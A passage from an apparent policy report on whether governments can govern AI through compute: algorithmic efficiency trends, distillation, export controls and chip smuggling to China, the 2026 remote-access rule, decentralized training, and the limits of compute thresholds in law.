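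Some recent models already fall below legal compute thresholds that were meant for frontier models. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as Grok 4, released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Its estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but almost a hundred times higher.

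### Where algorithmic progress comes from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had produced the gains in algorithmic efficiency. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and found that most inventions saved little compute. Together, the changes they tested this way reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten.

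Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a leading design before 2017, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data also saves more at larger scales. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with less than 100-fold for small models. The Transformer and the better rule account for 88% of the 3,360-fold saving on a logarithmic scale.

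The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of the experiments. The test models had at most 29 million weights, and the 2023 compute budget is about 100,000 times larger than the budgets in the LSTM experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier reported that the same effect was negligible in historical data.

Better data is another explanation. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 operations, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while the newest design reduced it only 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which can learn from almost anything.

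If Gundlach and colleagues are right, historical rates may overstate how fast today's capabilities will get cheaper. Suppose developers had invented nothing since the Transformer but trained a larger one every year. Their efficiency would appear to grow each year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it would not grow at all when measured against the previous year's Transformers. A regulator estimating how long a threshold will last needs the comparison with the previous year's Transformers. But the finding would also mean that a new design whose advantage grows with scale would reduce the cost of the most expensive capabilities the most.

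### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training helps the largest developers as well as the smaller ones. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Hardware turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

**performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))**

As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. This is the *access effect*. The same amount of money also buys higher performance, which is the *performance effect*.

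Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and another group can spend $10 million. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, the group can match the company's current model in about 3.2 years. By then, the same $1 billion buys the company a model that would cost $100 billion today, so the company is as far ahead as before.

In reality, the leaders also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If the company in the example did the same while the group's budget stayed fixed, the group would need 4.2 years instead of 3.2 to match the model the company trains a year from now.

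Governments can keep control of frontier AI as costs fall, as long as more compute keeps producing better models and the worst dangers appear first in the most capable models. A government that oversees the few largest developers then sees new dangers before they spread. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time to prepare, for instance by having the leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and build defenses against them.

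The strategy fails if the danger depends on a model reaching a fixed level of capability rather than on being ahead of other models. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model exists. The better model may help defenders, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do, but even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design.

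The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now improves them very little. Leaders can also give up their advantage by publishing a model's weights, or lose it if someone steals the weights.

Secrecy, however, may keep smaller developers from benefiting from the latest advances, because leading developers publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that this could slow smaller developers considerably, but that they would still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stopped completely.

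### What did DeepSeek show?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, the next month. According to DeepSeek, training V3 took 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. NVIDIA's share price fell by around 17% after R1 came out.

Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that many commentators had concluded that export controls had failed and that leading models did not need huge numbers of advanced chips. He found some merit in the first conclusion but rejected the second.

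In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, but still somewhat worse, so a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

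The $5.6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 NVIDIA chips, worth about $1 billion, which it could use for experiments. Some were types that the United States still allowed it to buy, and others had probably shipped before a ban. Amodei therefore did not see V3 as proof that the controls had failed. He expected developers to spend their savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips, and he thought the controls could still keep China from getting the millions of chips needed for much more powerful AI.

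Amodei has a stake in this, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. But Epoch AI's figures also suggest that V3's efficiency gain was ordinary. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on Epoch's capability index with about a sixth of the estimated training compute. That implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell at least 2.9-fold a year, well within the usual range.

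DeepSeek's success was therefore a good example of the access effect but weak evidence about the frontier. Later results are more awkward for supporters of the controls. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from a site where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and DeepSeek's had 1,424, so voters would prefer DeepSeek's answer about 39% of the time. Anthropic says that Chinese developers are not far behind, and attributes this to loopholes in the controls and large-scale copying from American models.

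### Learning from a stronger model

The copying that Anthropic complains about is a form of *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model, or teacher, many questions and collects its answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. These examples are cleaner and more relevant than ordinary web pages, so the student needs less training. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

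Distillation makes control harder because a developer can benefit from a large cluster without owning or renting one. It also distorts measurements of training compute. Ho points out that researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student model and leave out the much larger amount used to train the teacher model. A law that counted the same way would make a distilled model look far less capable than it is.

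But distillation requires an existing model to act as the teacher, so it helps followers catch up with existing models and does much less for anyone trying to build the first model with a new capability. Distillation also makes models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of given quality to about a third each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of this.

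### From the frontier to a gaming computer

Epoch AI measured how long frontier performance takes to reach a single gaming GPU that costs under $2,500. It calculated that the largest model that fits in the card's memory has about 40 billion weights, if each takes up roughly 4 bits. It then compared the best open-weight models of that size, whose weights anyone can download, with the best models of any kind. The average lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures and 12 months on the fourth, which records users' preferences. The data end in August 2025.

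The real lag may be longer, since developers of small models often tune them to do well on popular tests. Reasoning models also write long answers that take up extra memory, which leaves less room for the model itself.

Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In the first five months of 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models, or six months by a stricter test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6–7 months. These models need much more than a gaming computer, and Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that far fewer people can afford to run a leading model than can download one.

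These lags are much shorter than the 3.2 years in the earlier example because the user runs a model that a company with a large cluster has already trained and given away. Whether a frontier capability reaches home computers within a year therefore depends mostly on what a few well-equipped developers decide to release, and a government can still influence that decision.

### Does better research need more chips?

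If algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, then restricting compute would also slow the progress that weakens the restriction. Gundlach and colleagues think this is plausible. An invention whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without large clusters could overlook it. Conversely, ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones.

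*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless *T* also rises. Under this formula, a cap on compute would also cap the benefit of better algorithms.

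But the same paper offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large clusters because they kept building larger ones. Under a strict cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work on small clusters, much as Hwang warned in 2018. Past experience can't settle which explanation is right, because the leading developers have never worked under a lasting cap.

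AI systems now do some of the research themselves, so future progress could be faster than all the historical rates. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This increase suggests that programming has become faster, but it does not measure how much less compute a given capability now requires. Improving data may be especially easy to automate, because an AI system can try many ways of filtering a dataset and test which one works.

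Researchers disagree about how far this can go. In February 2026, Ho expected shortages of compute to hold back automated research, but still saw roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within one year. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI adds that millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

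Even a modest acceleration in algorithmic progress would matter for compute governance. If the rate rose from threefold to tenfold a year and everyone shared in the gains, the group with $10 million would match the billion-dollar model in 21 months instead of 38. But the companies with the most chips can run the most automated researchers, and they may keep their discoveries secret. In that case, other groups would at first fall further behind the frontier, and the cost of older capabilities would drop suddenly once the methods leaked.

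## Can control survive the chips already sold and the chips made elsewhere?

Export controls and production limits do not affect the *installed base*, meaning all AI chips already sold and in working order. They affect Chinese-made chips only indirectly, through the machines and memory that Chinese factories need.

### The installed base

The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 22 million H100s, based on the figure in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) that 660,000 H100-equivalents are roughly 3% of the total. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

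A ban on new sales would leave the installed base in place. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 43,000 H100s for 90 days, so if every installed chip were an H100, their owners could carry out about 500 such runs at once. A government that worries about what people can do with today's chips therefore has to regulate their use.

New sales matter much more for who leads than chips already sold, because the stock is growing fast. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA alone to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, slightly more than the whole world had at the start of the year.

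Suppose two countries each have a million H100s and one loses all access to new chips. The table shows that country's stock as a share of the other's, assuming no chips wear out.

| Years after the cutoff | Other country's stock grows 2.5-fold a year | Other country's stock grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 83% |
| 2 | 16% | 69% |
| 3 | 6% | 58% |

With fast growth, the cutoff takes away most of the country's relative position within two years. With slow growth, the country still has more than half as much compute as its rival after three years. In both cases, it keeps its million chips and can repeat any training run it could do before, with better algorithms each year.

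The disadvantage may grow even faster for running AI agents. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The old chips also wear out, though probably slowly. In 2025, the largest cloud companies generally assumed in their accounts that servers last five or six years. If a sixth of the original chips failed each year, the country in the example would have half a million left after three years. But companies often retire working chips because newer ones use less electricity for the same work, and an owner who cannot buy newer ones has less reason to do so. The H100, which began shipping in 2022, is still about twice as fast as the best chip Huawei makes in 2026.

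### Diverted chips

Smuggling lets a country that has lost legal access to chips keep adding to its stock. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It got about 530,000 from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and about 700,000 from evidence about sellers inside China. Both estimates require a guess about how much of the trade stays hidden. For the first, it assumed that about 25% of diversion is discovered, partly because investigators detect a similar share of tax evasion, but it allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

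Publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. One concerns about 50,000 chips that NVIDIA could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. NVIDIA later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

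Earlier estimates were lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

The newest estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. That much power would run about 1.2 million H100s, at nearly 1.3 kilowatts each, or a smaller number of newer chips with more total computing power. The two estimates are compatible, because Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone was 480,000 H100-equivalents, and another year at that rate would bring its total to about 1.1 million.

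SemiAnalysis has not published the full calculation behind the 1.5 gigawatts, but it gives some supporting trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of this gap has a legitimate explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is what a server full of advanced AI chips costs. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, this would be about 220,000 chips.

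Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar mismatch for the two previous years. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Export controls are meant to limit China's stock of chips, and smuggled chips are a large part of that stock. NVIDIA calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket," as Tom's Hardware reports in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is roughly right compared with the world's stock.

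### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies also rent American chips that never enter China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that the foreign cloud capacity available to China is equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

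Most of this rental was legal until November 19, 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put an interim final rule into effect, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, and the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based there. Officials decide applications case by case.

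Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance used in US export rules. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. They would fill 95 servers and draw roughly one megawatt. Fewer than 190 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips would reach the same threshold.

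This is a very low limit for training. At 30% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could run 19 copies of a frontier model at 40 chips each, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict both training and running advanced models.

The limit applies to a single data center or a group of "linked" ones. Sites count as linked if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether officials might count them together toward the limit.

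The rule also covers chips that operators already own. If a data center starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions." That threat works because the installed base is growing so quickly that an operator that cannot buy new chips will soon have a much smaller share of the market.

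The rule requires a license for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts American companies operating there if the exporter files reports. Early reports suggest that companies take the rule seriously. Nanos and colleagues relay accounts that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

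The license requirement still has several gaps. It does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, and officials cannot easily tell from outside whether a cluster is being used for these systems or to train a language model. The requirement also applies only if the exporter knows about the prohibited use. Finally, it covers only exports and transfers abroad, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

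### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Because each is much slower than NVIDIA's current chips, the 2026 total is equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of NVIDIA's output. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has too few chips even for its Chinese customers and has put off selling them abroad, so other countries cannot yet use them as an alternative to American chips.

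The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But most AI chips also need this memory, and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

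By then, the speed of each chip will matter more. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030. Huawei partly makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them, but this uses more electricity.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest American site by this measure. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the same figures imply about 0.8 for Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028.

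Comparing two sites is a poor guide to the countries' totals, because Chinese companies also use smuggled, rented and legally imported chips. The table lists the main recent estimates. They cannot simply be added up, because they cover different periods and rented capacity can be withdrawn.

| Source of compute for Chinese companies | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud capacity | about 1 million | 2026 |
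| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 2024–2025 |
| Licensed H200s | about 40,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 |

The figure in the last row comes from Grunewald and could have been much larger. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule on H200s could permit sales of up to one million chips, with more total computing power than everything Huawei makes this year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would exceed China's own production until at least 2028 or 2029. For the next few years, then, China's supply depends more on US and Chinese government decisions about American chips than on Huawei's progress.

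### The gap in 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates how US policy could change the balance between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, the Trump administration makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. Rhodium Group then varies how quickly China expands its own chip production.

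| Scenario | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Critics of strict controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry faster. Suppose strict enforcement does lead to fast growth in Chinese production, and managed access to slow growth. The United States would then have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, but its lead in 2027 would be larger under strict enforcement. On these numbers, strict controls may gain little by 2030, but there is no sign that they would backfire by then. The critics could still be right about the 2030s, which the scenarios do not cover.

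Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that rapid growth would be difficult, though other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Rhodium Group expects a muddled outcome between the two scenarios, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

Even the widest gap would leave China with a great deal of compute. The US share of the 2025 stock implies about 16 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had only that many, a seventeenth would be over 900,000, enough for about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. By 2030 both countries will probably have far more. Export controls might therefore keep China well behind the frontier without preventing it from training a model that reaches some fixed, dangerous level of capability.

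### Training across many sites

A developer with enough chips could also try to avoid attention by spreading them out. *Decentralized training* means training one model on chips in several places, connected by long-distance links. Large companies already do a version of this, as Google did when it trained its 2023 model Gemini Ultra in more than one data center. This barely hinders detection because these companies' sites are enormous and easy to see, but training across many small sites would hinder it much more.

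The difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different examples, and after every step the groups combine their adjustments to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, each exchange involves 16 trillion bits, which takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the computation in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would spend more than 99% of their time waiting. A private fiber network a thousand times as fast would cut the exchange to less than two seconds, but these networks are expensive and hard to hide.

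Newer methods exchange data less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With eight groups of chips, it worked about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, the sites would train for 83 minutes and then exchange data for 27. Compressing each number to 4 bits would shorten the exchange to under 7 minutes, so the chips would sit idle about 7% of the time.

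DeepMind's test models had at most 400 million weights, however, and training tends to become less efficient as developers split it among more sites. Each site also has to hold a full copy of the model, unless the sites communicate far more often. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so each site would need at least 200 H100s to train a model with a trillion weights.

Public projects have shown that the approach works at moderate scale. In November 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights using machines on three continents. In March 2026, a project called Templar released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens using computers connected over the internet. By the usual formula, training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which about 200 H100s could do in 90 days. The largest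 training run in Epoch AI's data, for Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as many.

Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model this way, but a government might manage it with reliable machines and good network connections. It could divide the 43,000 H100s in the earlier example among 100 sites, each drawing about half a megawatt before cooling. Satellite images would be nearly useless for finding sites that small. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, but those sites are generally hundreds of times larger.

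The government would still need all 43,000 chips, and if they came from registered sales, auditors could notice them missing. A run as large as Grok 4's would take about 215,000 H100s, or 500 such sites, and each added site means more people who have to keep the secret. Decentralized training is therefore most useful to a country that already has a large stock of unregistered chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought China three times as many chips as a Grok 4-sized run would need by the end of 2025.

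## Which AI risks does compute governance miss?

A government that could track every AI chip would still miss some of the harm AI does. Some dangerous models need few chips, others are already on people's hard drives, and many harms depend on how people use a model rather than how its developer trained it. Compute thresholds are also based on the number of operations used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

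### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Biological sequences are strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. The two state laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

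The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk." The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

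The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to a change. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

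Regulators have good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, which would spare officials from supervising dozens of unremarkable models. But algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, since capable models such as Kimi K2.5 already fall below the current threshold.

### Does training compute track danger?

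Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds will probably fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. At the time, no government had given a scientific justification for setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but regulators want to know when a model will be able to help someone make a weapon, which is much harder to forecast. Compute thresholds also ignore safety training, so two models trained with the same number of operations fall under the same rules even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

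Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Comparing weights overstates the difference in compute, though, because developers can train a small model on more data. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training the smaller model took about a fifth as many operations, though it has less than a twentieth of the weights.

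Another of Hooker's objections is out of date. In 2024, no known model had reached 10^26 operations, so the US threshold seemed to cover only hypothetical models. Developers have since trained models above it.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, which usually makes it more capable, which usually increases the damage it can do, but all three relationships are imprecise. They still defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, a cloud company can check it without seeing any code, and a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. Capability tests are more accurate, but they can't be run until a model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using the threshold to determine which developers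 must test their models, and the test results to determine which safeguards they need.

Hooker also thinks compute could be one measure among several, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it is good enough to be the first filter. Later testing can correct a first filter's false alarms by clearing harmless models, but it may not catch the misses, because a developer below the threshold may never have to run the test that would reveal the danger.

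How much this matters depends on where dangers first appear. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. That is a good argument for using a compute threshold for early warning, but a weaker one for relying on it after models trained with less compute become as capable.

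Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators would examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep their workload predictable. But a model could fall out of the top 10% as better ones are released and still be dangerous. Developers would also find it hard to know before training whether the rules would apply to them, since that would depend on what their competitors released.

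### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers build a language model in stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict text. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They gave it because later stages usually added about 1% to the compute, and developers repeat those stages so often that constant recounting would be a burden. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using thousands of GPUs for a single run of reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million for the larger model. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% of an H100's peak speed, that would pay for about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or 14% of the EU threshold.

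Which operations a regulator counts also matters. Updating the weights accounted for only 43.5% of the cost of Xiaomi's run, while generating the attempts took 43.8% and grading them took 12.7%. A regulator that counted only the updates would miss more than half of the cost.

The law has largely dealt with this problem. The EU AI Act's explanatory text includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in training compute, and SB 53 includes reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), a report on another family of language models, shows how a developer can apply the EU's guidelines. It separately lists the 32 GPUs that graded answers during each stage of reinforcement learning and adds their operations to the total.

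### Inference scaling

Compute that people use after training is harder to regulate by law. *Inference scaling* means getting better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each question. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. OpenAI showed in 2024 that its o1 model solved more competition mathematics problems as it used more compute per problem.

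Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference**

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user then gives it 10,000 times the normal compute per question, an increase of four orders of magnitude. Under the rule, the exponent rises by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, from 24 to 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, well above every threshold in the table.

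Doing 10,000 times the usual work to answer a single question still takes far less compute than training the model. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, takes about 10^24 operations to train. Writing a normal answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and 10,000 times as much work takes 2 × 10^18, or about two hours on one H100 at 30% of its peak speed. Chips often run less efficiently when generating text, so the real time could be several times longer. At 30% of peak speed, a million such questions would keep about 870 H100s busy for 90 days. Someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question can therefore escape notice much more easily than a company offering the same quality of answer to the public.

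The main limit is that a model eventually stops improving, however long it works on a question. Many of the methods Ord describes reach such a plateau, and raising it took researchers considerable time. So a user with an ordinary model and many chips may get much less than the formula suggests. But developers were raising the plateaus quickly. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used.

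Legislators could try to count inference compute toward the threshold, but the same model would then be above the limit for one user and below it for another. Ord points out that the law would have to regulate dangerous uses as well as dangerous models. One alternative is a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would be more complicated and would also cover many harmless models.

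Inference scaling makes control of the chips themselves more useful in one way. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, its owner can run only 1% as many tasks on the same hardware. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights also has to pay for that compute. But inference can be spread across many sites, which makes the chips harder to find.

### Turning inference back into training

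A developer can also use a model's slow, careful answers to train a better model, then repeat the process. Google DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and its neural network learned to predict the results of that search. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

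After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had given it much of the benefit of search without the time search takes.

Ord thinks language models might improve in a similar way, but is unsure how far the process would go. It might stop producing gains early, need ever larger models or take years of engineering work. The EU threshold would count this compute, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a company deploys the model. Ord therefore warns that a company could greatly improve a model internally before any outsider knew. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act also covers most internal use, though nobody has worked out in detail what this means for inference.

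### Risks that need other tools

The next table lists risks that limits on compute would mostly miss. Some of the tools already exist, and none is complete.

| Risk | Why limits on compute miss it | Tools that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized biological models | Training may take only a few dozen chips | Screening of DNA orders, limits on access to dangerous data |
| Open-weight models already released | Nobody can recall the copies | Tests before the next release, defenses against known capabilities |
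| Removal of safeguards | One chip may be enough | Tests on versions without safeguards, filters outside the model |
| Misuse of lawful services | The user needs only an account | Identity checks, filters, usage limits, criminal law |
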